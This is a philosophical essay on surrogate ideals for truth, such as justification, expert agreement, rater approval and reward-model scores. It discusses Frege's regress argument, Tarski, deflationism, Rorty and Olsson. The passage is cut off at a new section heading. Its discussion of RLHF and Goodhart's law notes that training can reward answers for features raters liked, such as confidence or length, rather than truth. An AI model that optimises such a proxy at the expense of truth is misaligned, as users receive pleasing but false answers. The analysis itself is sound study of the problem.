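# The regress of surrogate ideals: replacing truth with better-understood targets

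## Truth as a target and what can stand in for it

Truth is the ordinary standard for beliefs, assertions and answers. Someone who asks who killed Caesar wants the true answer, and a historian who replies is trying to give it. But truth is hard to use as a standard, because philosophers have never agreed on a definition of it and nobody is in a position to check whether a great many claims are true. Philosophers have therefore proposed other targets, including justified belief, the agreement of ideal inquirers, coherence among beliefs, calibration (probabilities that match how often things happen) and formal proof. Engineers do something similar when they train a language model towards answers that human raters approve. A *surrogate ideal* is a standard that people adopt as their target in place of truth. Critics complain that every surrogate ideal either relies on truth or is so hard to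 apply that it needs a substitute of its own.

Take the claim that Brutus killed Caesar, and read it strictly: several men stabbed Caesar, and the claim is that Brutus gave the wound that killed him. Nobody can go and look. What people can do is move to a question that seems easier and, when that one proves hard as well, to another:

1. It is true that Brutus killed Caesar.
2. A person with all the surviving evidence, ample time and no stake in the matter would be justified in believing that Brutus killed Caesar.
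3. Historians of Rome agree that Brutus killed Caesar.
4. A rater, whom a company pays to grade a chatbot's answers, marks the answer "Brutus" correct.
5. A reward model, which predicts the verdicts of raters, gives the answer "Brutus" a high score.

Such a sequence is a *chain*, and each step in it from a target to its stand-in is a *link*. Moving down the chain makes judgments easier to get. We can't consult the perfectly placed judge, but we can consult historians; a rater is quicker than a panel of historians, and a reward model is quicker than a rater. The drawback is *divergence*, the extent to which a substitute and its target give different verdicts on the same claims. Suppose another man's dagger killed Caesar and the surviving sources contain no evidence of it. Then the claim is false, although the well-placed judge, the historians and the rater may all accept it and the reward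 model may score it highly. Or suppose the sources support Brutus only weakly. Historians may then withhold judgment, while a hurried rater who remembers the play marks "Brutus" correct.

### What a reward model is

The reward model is the least familiar item on the list. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used one to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions better. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train the reward model, a separate model that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, they trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward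 model scored highly. The roughly 31,000 prompts in that stage had no human labels, so the contractors' opinions affected the language model there only through the reward model's predictions.

A reward model is a function r that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, a) − r(x, b) is the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the choices raters made.

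The formula has no term for truth. r will tend to reward whatever answers raters tend to prefer, whether those are true answers or confident or lengthy ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their own contractors and researchers. Later descriptions are similar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the reward as coming from human judgment, human preference or a learned proxy of it, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Lambert also points out that training on human preferences is now one stage among several. Another stage uses tasks whose answers a program can verify.

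### The equivalence schema

The situation at the top of the chain is much simpler in one respect. The *equivalence schema* is the principle that "the claim that p is true if and only if p". Replacing p with a sentence gives a result that looks almost too obvious to write down, such as "the claim that Brutus killed Caesar is true if and only if Brutus killed Caesar".

Hardly anyone in the debate rejects the schema. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), the dispute is over whether its instances capture everything significant about truth, as deflationists hold. Their opponents hold that truth has a nature, such as correspondence to the facts or coherence with other beliefs, that explains why the instances hold. Both sides accept that "each proposition specifies its own condition for being true", as Horwich (1998) puts it in *Truth*, a leading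 statement of deflationism.

If that is right, then in a sense everyone knows what would make the claim about Brutus true, which is that he killed Caesar. Nobody can settle whether he did, and the schema doesn't help, because it gives a condition but no method for finding out whether the condition holds. Not knowing what truth is differs from not knowing whether a given claim is true, and a substitute for truth that remedies one kind of ignorance may not remedy the other.

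The word "true" also lets people state the target. A careful person could resolve to accept that Brutus killed Caesar only if Brutus killed Caesar, to accept that Cassius killed Caesar only if Cassius killed Caesar, and so on for every claim, but the list would never end. "Accept only what is true" covers the whole list. The encyclopedia reports that most deflationists think this power to generalise is the reason people have the concept of truth.

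Replacing "true" in the schema with the name of a substitute gives sentences such as "Historians agree that Brutus killed Caesar if and only if Brutus killed Caesar." The substitute differs from truth exactly where a sentence of this form is false.

### What Tarski proved

In a 1933 paper, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski used a version of the schema to test definitions of "true sentence" for formal languages, which, like the language of arithmetic, have exact rules of grammar. His test, known as Convention T, requires that every instance of the schema for the language be derivable from a satisfactory definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains why this requirement looks paradoxical at first. Proving that a definition picks out exactly the true sentences seems to require an earlier account of the true sentences to compare it with, and then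 an earlier one still. Tarski avoided this regress by comparing the definition with the instances themselves. There are generally infinitely many, but none needs a prior definition of truth on its right-hand side.

Tarski also proved that no consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Such a language can assign numbers to its sentences and so, in effect, refer to them. Suppose it also contained a formula that held of exactly the true sentences. One could then construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". By the schema, that sentence would be true if and only if it was not true. This is a contradiction, so the language contains no such formula. One can define truth for the language in a stronger language, as Tarski did for several cases, but defining truth for the stronger language requires one that is stronger still.

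The theorem concerns what certain languages can define, and it does not stop anyone from aiming at truth. A historian who wants to know about Brutus, for example, needs only one instance of the schema, which the theorem does not affect. Davidson (1996), in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, accepts that truth is indefinable but denies that this makes the concept "mysterious, ambiguous, or untrustworthy". On his view, one explains truth by tracing its connections with belief, desire, meaning and action, much as a theory of measurement constrains a notion it leaves undefined.

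The theorem also does not make truths uncheckable. A child can check that seven and five make twelve, although the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Claims about Caesar are hard to check because the witnesses are dead, not because of the theorem.

### Two ways to replace truth, and two sorts of replacement

"Replacing truth with X" can mean defining truth as X, or pursuing X and leaving the definition of truth alone. Davidson's targets are of the first kind. He counts Michael Dummett's justified assertability, Hilary Putnam's ideally justified assertability and the various coherence theories as "attempts at substitutes for definitions", even where their proponents claim to offer no strict definition. *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (Rorty, 2010) is relevant to the second. Rorty says pragmatists distrust the distinction between justification and truth because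 it makes no difference to anyone's decisions about what to do. One can agree with him about decisions and still think that "true" and "justified" mean different things.

The two proposals face different tests. If someone defines truth as whatever historians would agree on, a single possible case in which they would agree and be wrong refutes the definition. Someone who only recommends pursuing agreement can admit that case and keep the recommendation, provided that the pursuit goes well enough overall, though they then have to explain what "well enough" means. Similarly, Tarski's theorem bears on attempts to define truth but not directly on advice about what to pursue.

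A surrogate ideal also differs from an *operational proxy*, which is something people can measure now and use to tell whether a surrogate ideal has been met. The verdict of the perfectly placed judge is a surrogate ideal, and no one can measure it directly. The rater's mark and the reward model's score are operational proxies. Expert agreement can be either, which often causes confusion. What historians would accept after unlimited inquiry is an ideal, while the result of last spring's questionnaire is a proxy. If the respondents were careless, that is a good objection to the questionnaire but not to the ideal. Similarly, the fact that questionnaires are inexpensive is no reason to favor the ideal.

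### How a substitute can depend on truth

Critics who say that a substitute "presupposes truth" may have any of three complaints in mind.

*Dependence by definition* means that one cannot define the substitute without using the notion of truth. An example is defining good conditions for judging as those under which people reach true conclusions.

*Dependence by measurement* means that only someone who already has truth values for some claims can score the substitute. For example, to check whether it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster announced a 70 per cent chance of rain, someone has to record which days it rained.

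*Dependence by rationale* means that people want the substitute because it tends to lead to truth. For example, an editor insists on two independent sources because she expects stories with two sources to be false less often.

The editor's rule depends on truth only in its rationale. She can state it without the word "true" and check that her reporters obey it by counting sources. A complaint about measurement is also narrower than it may sound, since measurement requires truth values for only some claims. The forecaster's record on past days, when anyone could see whether it rained, may be good evidence about tomorrow.

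### The upward and the downward regress

Asking what a substitute for truth means, or why anybody should want it, can bring truth back into the answer. This is the upward regress, and it arises when the substitute depends on truth for its definition or its rationale. Gottlob Frege held a sweeping version of it, on which every definition of truth already uses truth. Strictly speaking, this is closer to a circle, and it becomes a regress when someone proposes a new substitute each time truth reappears.

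If it is hard to tell whether the substitute has been attained, we need a proxy for it, and that proxy may need checking too. This is the downward regress, which the five statements about Caesar illustrate, and it has no natural stopping point. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to know whether their results held beyond the contractors who had supplied the training data, so they asked other contractors, who preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate. That is useful evidence about whether raters agree with one another, but it leaves open whether they are right. To test truthfulness, the researchers used, among other tests, TruthfulQA, a public benchmark whose makers had already decided which answers to count as true.

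The upward and the downward regress are different, and either can hold without the other. The editor's rule leads upward, because her reason for it is truth, but it hardly leads downward at all, because anyone can count to two. Now imagine a textbook publisher who wants only sentences to which no historian will object, and who wants this purely to avoid complaints. His reason does not lead back to truth. Yet he cannot consult every historian, so he needs a sample, and then some ground for thinking that the sample is representative. (Davidson would add that the historians' beliefs already involve truth, since he thinks that nobody can understand belief without it. If so, the publisher's standard leads upward as well, though by a longer route.)

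The downward regress carries a further risk once people optimise for the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that an observed statistical regularity tends to break down when people put pressure on it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe how the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimisation.

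Training a language model puts this kind of pressure on a reward model, because training favours whatever raises the score. An answer can raise the score by being true or by having some other feature that raters happened to like. This example involves a single link, so it doesn't show how errors accumulate over several.

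## The argument that every definition of truth already uses truth

The best-known source of the upward regress is an argument that the German logician Gottlob Frege gave in an unfinished essay, "Logic" (1897), and again in "The Thought" (1918). He aimed it directly at the correspondence theory, on which an idea is true if it agrees with reality, but he believed that it defeats every definition of truth. Frege uses "thought" to mean what a sentence expresses, not a mental event, so two people who believe that Brutus killed Caesar accept the same thought.

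Suppose that someone defines truth by a characteristic C. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A thought is true if and only if it has C.
2. So to find out whether the thought that Brutus killed Caesar is true, we must find out whether it has C.
3. To find out whether it has C, we must find out whether it is true that it has C.
4. That is another question about whether something is true. By the definition, we must now find out whether a second thought, the thought that the first one has C, itself has C.
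5. The same thing happens again, so we go round in a circle or on without end.

It makes no difference what C is. Frege infers that truth is too simple to reduce to anything simpler, though in 1918 he claims only that this is probable.

Step 3 looks like the weak one. Heck and May, in *The Birth of Semantics*, find an apparent non sequitur here, since surely a person can ask whether 5 is prime without asking whether it is true that 5 is prime. If nobody can, they add, a regress threatens whether or not truth has a definition. Künne (2008), in *Frege on Truths, Truth and the True*, calls the argument enthymematic, meaning that it relies on an unstated premise. There is a clue in the lines that follow the argument in "Logic", where Frege writes that anyone who asserts that 2 and 3 make 5 thereby asserts that it is true that they do. His readers disagree about how to turn that remark into a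 premise.

### What drives the argument

Michael Dummett took Frege to be arguing from an infinite regress. On his reconstruction, if truth is defined as having some characteristic C, then to judge that something has C one must first decide whether it is true that it has C, and before that whether it is true that this is true, and so on. Nobody could apply such a definition, so it is absurd. Dummett thought the argument fails, and on this reading it clearly does. If every judgment required an earlier one, nobody could judge even that 5 is prime, whether or not truth was defined.

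Stepanians (2003), in *Why Frege Thought It to Be "Probable" That Truth Is Indefinable*, doubts that Frege would have used such a premise. Frege regarded wondering whether 5 is prime and wondering whether it is true that 5 is prime as the same act, described in two ways. If so, there is no series of acts, and so no regress. In an earlier text, Frege had compared someone trying to define truth to a man on a treadmill, where each step up sinks back to where it started.

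According to Stepanians, the man on the treadmill fails to gain new knowledge. A good definition breaks a question into others that we can answer separately. If knowledge is justified true belief, we can ask whether Anna believes that the bank is open, whether she has a good reason to, and whether it is open. Someone with no concept of knowledge could answer all three, and could learn the concept that way. This is impossible with truth, because asking whether a thought has C is already asking whether it is true that the thought has C. The definition might be correct, but nobody who lacked the concept could learn it from the definition. This reading explains why Frege wrote "probable", but it also weakens the argument. Stepanians concedes that the argument works only against definitions that list characteristics.

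In *Frege's Choice*, Kim (2021) revives the regress with a different premise, about what judging is. Frege held that to judge is to acknowledge the truth of a thought. Suppose that truth is a property, as it must be if a definition can list its characteristics. Then to acknowledge that a thought is true is to ascribe a property to it, which is itself a judgment. So judging that 5 is prime consists in judging that the thought that 5 is prime is true, which consists in judging that this second thought is true, and so on. Since each judgment consists in the next, the regress leaves us unable to say what judging that 5 is prime amounts to.

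An obvious objection is that Frege identified the thought that 5 is prime with the thought that it is true that 5 is prime, so all these judgments are one. But Kim argues that Frege was not entitled to this identity here, because the argument assumes that truth is a property in order to refute that assumption. Frege believed that if truth were a property, the two thoughts would differ, since one would be about a number and the other about a thought. Stepanians relies on the identity and therefore finds a circle in the text, while Kim finds a regress.

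If Kim is right, Frege had to give up either his view of judgment or the idea that truth is a property, and he gave up the second. A reader could just as well give up Frege's view of judgment. The philosopher Peter Hanks, for instance, holds that to judge that 5 is prime is to predicate primeness of 5. On this view, ascribing truth to a thought is a separate act that judging doesn't require, so the regress never starts.

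Frege's view that to judge is to acknowledge the truth of a thought also seems to conflict with the fact that people often judge falsely, since nobody can acknowledge the truth of something false. Johnston (2021), in *Frege, the self-consciousness of judgement, and the indefinability of truth*, answers that Frege was describing judgment from the inside. Someone who judges that Cassius killed Caesar takes herself to be recognising a truth, even if she is wrong. Johnston thinks the indefinability of truth follows from this feature of judgment.

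Heck and May agree that there is a vicious regress but draw only the narrower conclusion that judging is not the predication of truth. Following Dummett, they add that a regress of commitments would be harmless, because one can have a commitment without making the corresponding judgment. Perhaps anyone who judges that 5 is prime is also committed to the claim that it is true that 5 is prime, and to endless further claims of this kind.

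### One step or two

Most versions of the argument face a simpler reply. Speaks (2005), in *Skepticism about truth*, distinguishes two ways in which establishing one claim might involve establishing another. The second claim may follow trivially from the first, or we may have to establish the second before we can establish the first. Only the latter would stop us from finishing an inquiry. Establishing that Brutus killed Caesar involves establishing that it is true that he did, but only because the second claim follows trivially from the first by the equivalence schema.

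Asay (2021), in *Primitivism about Truth*, tests Frege's argument on the correspondence definition of truth, by which "Elijah is an echidna" is true if and only if it corresponds with the facts. The argument then needs two assumptions about the order in which we find things out, and Asay rejects both.

One assumption behind the argument is that we must use a concept's definition to find out whether the concept applies. But a person can find out whether Ms. Marzipan is married by asking her, without having any view about how to define marriage. Likewise, a visitor to the zoo can learn that "Elijah is an echidna" is true by asking a reliable keeper. She can then infer that the sentence corresponds with the facts.

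The other assumption is that before we can learn that the sentence corresponds with the facts, we must learn that it is *true* that it does. Even if definitions did settle the order of inquiry, the definition of truth as correspondence would not support this assumption. Under that definition, we would look for correspondence first and then conclude that the sentence is true, but the regress now requires the reverse order. The visitor can therefore infer the whole infinite series of claims as soon as she has asked the keeper, just as someone who counts five eggs in a box can infer that there are fewer than six, fewer than seven, and so on for ever.

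Correspondence is perhaps too easy a test, because we can only check whether a sentence about an echidna corresponds with the facts by examining the echidna. Let C instead be agreement among historians of Rome, and suppose a researcher asks all of them who killed Caesar and they all answer "Brutus". She can tell from counting the replies that the claim that Brutus killed Caesar has C. She did not first have to find out whether it was true that the historians agree, because the count settled that too.

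The definition does fail at the next step, but for a different reason. Under the definition, the claim that the historians agree about Brutus is true only if they also agree *that they agree*. Suppose they do agree about Brutus but have no opinion about one another's views. The claim is then true by the equivalence schema but not by the definition. The proponent could limit the definition to claims about ancient Rome, but would then need another account of truth for claims about historians.

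The example also suggests that the treadmill is a misleading picture. The researcher can find out whether the historians agree. That may be a question about truth, as Frege thought every question is, but it is a different question from whether Brutus killed Caesar. If truth about Rome were agreement among historians, her count would settle who killed Caesar. The definition would therefore be very useful to someone who had the concept of truth but no witnesses, even though it would be useless to someone without the concept.

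None of this affects the regress that Kim describes, because in that regress each judgment consists in the next one, and the order in which we find things out is irrelevant. So Frege's argument seems to be only as strong as his account of judgment.

### Truth as a basic concept

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion without that account. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato tries to define knowledge as true belief with something added. He fails to work out what must be added, but he does not worry about truth. Davidson finds it odd that philosophers since Plato have found truth obscure when trying to define it but perfectly clear when they needed it to define knowledge or memory.

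He suggests this is because truth is one of the most elementary concepts we have, along with belief, cause and the good, and we should not expect to find anything simpler to define such concepts with. The short formulas that philosophers have offered for truth keep meeting counterexamples, which supports his view. He also rules out looser substitutes for a definition: "In the case of truth, there is no short substitute." His argument is a good reason to expect the next attempt to fail, but it does not prove that it must.

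Davidson proposes to treat truth the way Frank Ramsey treated degrees of belief, instead of defining it. We can't observe how strongly a person believes something, but Ramsey showed that if her preferences fit a rational pattern, we can work out from them both how strongly she believes various things and how much she wants them. Similarly, an observer who sees which sentences a speaker accepts, and in what circumstances, can work towards a theory of when those sentences are true. These observations give the concept of truth its content without a definition. Glanzberg, in *The Concept of Truth*, suggests that these connections with meaning and belief at first looked like the groundwork for Davidson's theory of truth but came to be the whole of it.

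Asay defends a more explicit thesis, primitivism, on which no concept is more fundamental than truth. The thesis is about the concept of truth, not the property. If truth were a basic property, like electric charge, then "Some penguins live in Australia" would be true because it had that property, not because of where penguins live. A concept is basic if a person can have it without first having others. Nobody can have the concept of a bachelor without the concepts of male and unmarried, but Asay thinks that we can have the concept of truth without those of correspondence or coherence. Tarski's definitions are compatible with this view. Asay (2013) points out in *Tarski and Primitivism About Truth* that each definition covers a particular formal language, and that we judge whether it succeeds by a general notion of truth we already had.

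The first of his two main arguments is that definitions must end somewhere, or they would run in a circle or go on forever. Truth is a good candidate for a concept to leave undefined, because it applies to every subject and appears in accounts of knowledge, assertion, meaning and much else. This argument shows that some concepts are basic, but it only makes it plausible that truth is one of them.

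The other argument is a repaired version of Frege's. Someone who thinks that echidnas are mammals and penguins are fish needs the concept of conjunction, although the thought is not about conjunction. Asay holds that truth belongs to the structure of every thought in much the same way. A definition of truth expresses a thought, so it uses the concept it was meant to explain. As evidence, he asks us to imagine that the United States and Canada will merge in 2076, and then to imagine that it is *true* that they will. There is no difference between the two, and he concludes that the first already involved the concept of truth.

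This evidence is weaker than it looks. If adding "it is true that" to a thought changes nothing, that may be because the thought already involved truth or because the phrase has no content of its own.

### The deflationist answer

Deflationists take the second view. Kangilaski (2008), in *A Modest Minimalism?*, describes them as denying that truth has an essence or can be analysed in other terms, and dates such views from Frege onwards. (It is disputable whether Frege himself was a deflationist, and Heck and May think that the regress argument doesn't support reading him as one.) For a deflationist, asking whether it is true that a thought has C is just a longer way of asking whether it has C, so step 3 of Frege's argument only changes the wording.

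If the word "true" serves only to endorse claims, then the target that substitutes are supposed to replace is just to say that p only if p. A historian who understands the sentence "Brutus killed Caesar" already understands this aim, so she needs a substitute only to check whether Brutus did it.

The deflationist answer also changes the meaning of the complaint that a substitute depends on truth by definition. If someone explains good conditions for judging as those that lead to true conclusions, a deflationist can drop the word "true" and say that in good conditions people conclude that Brutus killed Caesar only if he did, and so on for other claims. The explanation then no longer contains an unexplained concept of truth. But it is just as hard to use, because a person still has to know who killed Caesar to tell whether she is in such conditions.

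Davidson has two objections to the best-developed version of deflationism, Horwich's. In "the proposition that Socrates is wise is true if and only if Socrates is wise", the words "Socrates is wise" occur once as part of a name for a proposition and once as an ordinary sentence, and Davidson cannot see how they can function the same way in both places. He also denies that we can explain what it is to understand a sentence without using the concept of truth. Horwich says that understanding a sentence is knowing when it is assertible, but he allows that the conditions for asserting it may include its being true.

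These are serious objections to the claim that the schema exhausts the concept of truth. They are weaker objections to the deflationist's description of the historian's aim, because Davidson accepts Tarski's form of the schema, which concerns the sentences of a given language, and the historian can use that form to state her aim.

### Defining truth by C and pursuing C

Every version of Frege's argument assumes that a thought is true if and only if it has property C. Someone who merely pursues C need not accept this. Suppose the researcher only wants answers on which historians agree. Frege could tell her that asking whether they agree means asking whether it is *true* that they agree. She can accept this and keep counting the historians who agree, since she needs the truth about what historians think, not about who killed Caesar.

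Frege's point, if it is right, applies to every inquiry. An editor who counts the sources for a story and judges that there are two is acknowledging a truth. Every target depends on truth in this way, including truth itself, so the dependence is no reason to prefer one target to another. To show that a particular substitute fails, a critic has to find a more specific fault, such as that its description already includes being right, or that false claims often meet it. Rorty, who recommends that inquirers aim at justification, could accept that truth is indefinable without changing his advice.

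## Justified belief in place of truth

The most familiar substitute for truth is justification. A person is justified in a belief when she has good enough reasons for it, though on the usual view she can still be wrong. A historian can show colleagues her reasons for believing that Brutus killed Caesar, but she can't show them the murder. Some pragmatists, philosophers who judge ideas by the difference they make in practice, conclude that inquirers should aim at justification rather than truth. Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded pragmatism, once proposed an even less demanding target.

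### Peirce on settled belief

In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), Peirce describes inquiry as a struggle to get from doubt, which is uncomfortable, to belief that a person is prepared to act on. He concludes that "the sole object of inquiry is the settlement of opinion", and thinks we are wrong to imagine that we also want our opinions to be true. On his view, someone who firmly believes that Brutus killed Caesar is satisfied, whether or not he did. Peirce adds that nothing outside her knowledge can motivate her, because it does not affect her mind. It doesn't help to say that she wants a belief she *thinks* is true, since she thinks that about every belief she has.

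Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, objects to the claim about what can affect the mind. If I look out of the window and come to believe there is a tree outside, the tree normally caused my belief. Truth is independent of the mind in that it does not depend entirely on what we want, but facts can still affect us. Peirce himself writes later in the same essay that real things affect our senses according to regular laws.

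Olsson thinks Peirce makes a stronger point when he says that a believer is satisfied whether her belief is true or false. Until she inquires further, she cannot distinguish believing something from believing it truly. But someone who wanted only to be rid of doubt could do so by ignoring all evidence against her opinion, and few people would call that successful inquiry.

Peirce would not have called it that either. His essay compares four ways of settling opinion: clinging to what one already believes, accepting what the powerful say, believing whatever seems agreeable to reason, and science. Someone who clings to his opinions may not care whether they are true, so Peirce can't assume that he does. But even he wants opinions that last, and Peirce argues that only science provides them. Olsson suggests that this is the best way to read the essay. Settled belief is then an aim that all parties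 can accept at the start of the argument, and Peirce did not need to call it the only one. (His later idea that truth is what inquirers would finally agree on is a separate proposal.)

### Rorty on the need to justify

Rorty's target is justified belief, which is more demanding than settled belief. Suppose the historian begins to doubt that Brutus killed Caesar. If she has a specific reason for doubt, such as that her main source wrote long after the murder, she can resolve the doubt only by looking for more reasons for and against the belief. She has no separate way of checking whether it is true. If her doubt is as abstract as Descartes's, so that nothing she does could resolve it, Rorty thinks she should ignore it. In the same essay, first published in 1995, he writes that obeying a commandment to seek the truth "will produce no behavior not produced by the need to offer justification".

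Rorty is not defining truth here. In *What's the Use of Truth?*, a debate with the French philosopher Pascal Engel, he readily admits that truth and justification are different concepts.

But Rorty's argument needs more than the claim about behaviour. *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* (2005) illustrates this with an archer who wants to hit the bull's-eye and to please the goddess Diana. If hitting bull's-eyes is the only way to please Diana, the second goal doesn't change what the archer does. Yet if Diana exists, the archer still has two goals, one concerning a target and the other a goddess's mood. To conclude that the archer has only one goal, we need to add that Diana doesn't exist. Similarly, Rorty adds the deflationist view that truth is not a further property that a justified belief might have or lack.

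Rorty also thinks that people would be humbler and more tolerant if they aimed at justification instead of truth. Olsson suggests that the argument about behaviour supports this case for giving up the goal of truth by implying that we would lose nothing by doing so.

### What makes a goal rational

To find out whether we would lose anything, Olsson turns to management science, and in particular to a theory of goals by Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson. People usually set a goal in order to achieve it, so a goal does its job if setting it makes success more likely. In symbols, a goal G is *achievement-inducing* for a person S when

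P(S attains G | S sets herself G) > P(S attains G).

Nobody is likely to attain world peace, so for goals of that kind it is enough if setting the goal makes a person more likely to get closer to it. This condition can't be all there is to rational goal-setting, or we would all choose easy goals such as raising one hand. Olsson uses it to choose among goals that are equally attractive in other respects.

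To be useful, a goal should be precise about what to do and by when. People should be able to tell whether they have reached it and, if they haven't, how far they have to go. A traveller who wants to be in Geneva by tonight must be able to recognise Geneva, and it helps if she can tell on the way whether she is heading towards it. People must also be able to attain the goal, or at least approach it, and it should motivate them.

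These qualities can conflict. Edvardsson and Hansson compare two goals for a sports team. One is to win 12 of 20 games by at least two goals and another three by at least one, and never to lose by more than one. The other is to beat all opponents easily. The detailed goal gives the players more guidance, but the simple one may well motivate them to perform better. Organisations can have both advantages by combining an inspiring goal with more precise subgoals.

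"Find the truth about Caesar's death" is a poor goal for a historian by some of these standards. It suggests no particular method, and she won't know for certain when she has succeeded. "Find a justified answer" does better, since it directs her to look for reasons. Olsson grants Rorty all of this but denies that it makes justification the better goal. He thinks Peirce and Rorty each rely on a false general principle.

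Both principles concern pairs of goals, G1 and G2, that are *end-state evaluation equivalent*, meaning that a person who has attained one of them cannot tell which one she has attained.

- Peirce's Principle: if two goals are equivalent in this way and G1 is logically stronger than G2, then G2 is the more rational goal.
- Rorty's Principle: if two goals are equivalent in this way and G2 gives more direction about how to reach it, then G2 is the more rational goal.

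In Peirce's case, G1 is true belief and G2 is belief. True belief is logically stronger because anyone who has a true belief has a belief, but not the other way round. Rorty needs a different principle because a belief can be true without being justified and justified without being true. (The equivalence is also less exact in his case than Olsson allows. Someone who makes a lucky guess has a true belief and can tell perfectly well that she has no justification for it.)

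Olsson's counterexample to Peirce's Principle is a detector that shows whether the level of a dangerous pollutant in the air is above an agreed limit. The detector is sometimes wrong, and no other device is available. Suppose a user can aim either to use the detector and successfully determine whether the air is free of pollution, or just to use the detector. The first goal is logically stronger, but after taking a reading she cannot tell whether she has attained it or only the second. Peirce's Principle therefore implies that she should aim only to use the detector. Olsson finds this implausible, because finding out whether the air is safe is a much more inspiring goal. He gives no separate counterexample to Rorty's Principle, since he thinks it fails for the same reason. Giving direction is only one quality of a good goal, and a more motivating goal can be more rational overall.

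The example is convincing, but I doubt that inspiration is the reason. Olsson himself reports evidence that people try harder when they have specific and challenging goals than when they only have to do their best, and that their motivation often rises when they can check their progress. "Find the truth" looks more like "do your best" than a specific target, so this evidence may favour justification as the goal.

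The problem with G2 has a simpler explanation. Someone who wants to know whether the air is safe has a reason to service the detector and be suspicious of strange readings, while someone who only wants to use the detector does not. The two goals therefore lead to different behaviour, however inspired anyone feels. This counts against Peirce, but Rorty can reply that nobody is justified in trusting a detector she has never serviced, because looking after one's instruments is already part of justification.

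Olsson proposes to keep both goals, with truth as the high-level goal and justification as the subgoal that guides the work. He also mentions merging them into the single goal of justified true belief, the traditional definition of knowledge. He draws an analogy with a university that wants to produce high-quality research. Quality is hard to assess directly, so the university counts citations, articles in peer-reviewed journals and books from established publishers. Someone might argue, in Rorty's style, that the university can forget about quality because it has no other way to establish it. Olsson replies that the staff would lose a source of motivation, as well as their reason to change the indicators if researchers began to cite one another merely to raise their counts.

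The philosopher Peter Kroes objects that a goal is dangerous when it is highly motivating and nobody can tell whether they have reached it. People may persuade themselves that they have found the truth and then defend "their truth" almost regardless of the consequences. Kroes cites religious dogmatism and Thomas Kuhn's account of scientists who stick to an old paradigm no matter what. Olsson answers that Kuhn thought ordinary science needs this sort of commitment. That is a fair point about Kuhn, but it doesn't address the worry about dogmatism in religion or politics. Neither philosopher offers evidence on whether inquirers who aim at truth are more dogmatic than those who aim at justification.

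### Where truth and justification come apart

Engel's replies to Rorty do not rely on psychology. One concerns negation. Suppose that "true" meant "justified". We could then replace one word with the other in the equivalence schema:

p is justified if and only if p.

The same would hold for the opposite claim:

not-p is justified if and only if not-p.

Now take any p that is not justified. The first line implies not-p, and the second then implies that not-p is justified. So whenever we lacked justification for a claim, we would have justification for denying it. But if no source mentions Caesar's sandals, we are justified neither in believing that he owned an even number of them nor in denying it. "True" and "justified" must therefore differ in meaning. This is decisive against anyone who defines truth as justification, which Rorty had already agreed not to do.

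Engel also argues that justification presupposes truth, because reasons for believing that Brutus killed Caesar are reasons for believing that it is *true* that he did. Even if the word "true" adds nothing here, as deflationists hold, those reasons still have to bear on whether Brutus killed Caesar. If a patron offered historians money to believe it, the offer would not be a reason of the right kind. Rorty may not accept even this much. Knowles (2026) says in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism* that Rorty did not think justification has any essential connection with truth, and that he took actual debates about what to believe to depend on practical usefulness.

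Rorty's claim that the difference between truth and justification makes no difference to decisions also seems wrong when decisions are risky. Suppose a forager has good reasons to believe that some mushrooms are edible, and there is a 99 per cent chance that they are. If a good meal has a value of 1 and being poisoned has a value of −1,000, the expected value of eating the mushrooms is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, so she should leave them alone. She knows that her belief that they are edible is justified, but she should still avoid them because of the risk that it is false.

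The forager needs more justification for eating the mushrooms than for talking about them, because poisonous mushrooms will make her ill however good her reasons were for thinking them edible. Rorty could say that she is only comparing degrees of justification. But to explain why eating requires a higher degree, she has to distinguish between the mushrooms being edible and her being justified in thinking so, even if she doesn't use the word "true".

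The difference between justification and truth also matters when we assess other people's beliefs. *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* illustrates this with characters from *The Simpsons*. Homer believes that Bart has been arrested. Marge has to ask about Homer and his evidence to find out whether his belief is justified, but about Bart to find out whether it is true. For the second question, Homer's evidence matters to her only as a possible source of information. She may decide that the belief is true even though Homer got it from a hallucination.

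Rorty, however, was talking about what *I* should believe now, and in that case the two questions are harder to separate. The article assumes for the sake of argument that to be justified is to satisfy the standards of one's community. A person who wants only to be justified in this sense need only apply those standards, but a person who wants to believe that Bart has been arrested only if he has been must also care whether the standards are any good. If her community trusts a newspaper that has often been wrong about arrests, she has a reason to look elsewhere. So aiming at truth produces some extra behaviour, a readiness to criticise the standards themselves.

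This seems to me the best reply to Rorty, and it also supplies what Olsson's detector example needed. Rorty can escape it by saying that we should aim to satisfy our *best* standards, the ones we would have if we were as well informed and open-minded as we hope to be. The article replies that this makes truth a goal again. Suppose physicists want to know whether protons are larger than electrons. If they don't care whether it is true that protons are larger, then by the schema they don't care whether protons *are* larger. But then they can't care whether their belief would survive the scrutiny of better-informed people, who would be checking whether protons are larger. It also doesn't matter that the physicists can never be certain of success. An engineer can try to design the most efficient refrigerator possible without ever knowing whether she has done so, and the goal keeps her looking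 for improvements.

### Disagreement as a fault

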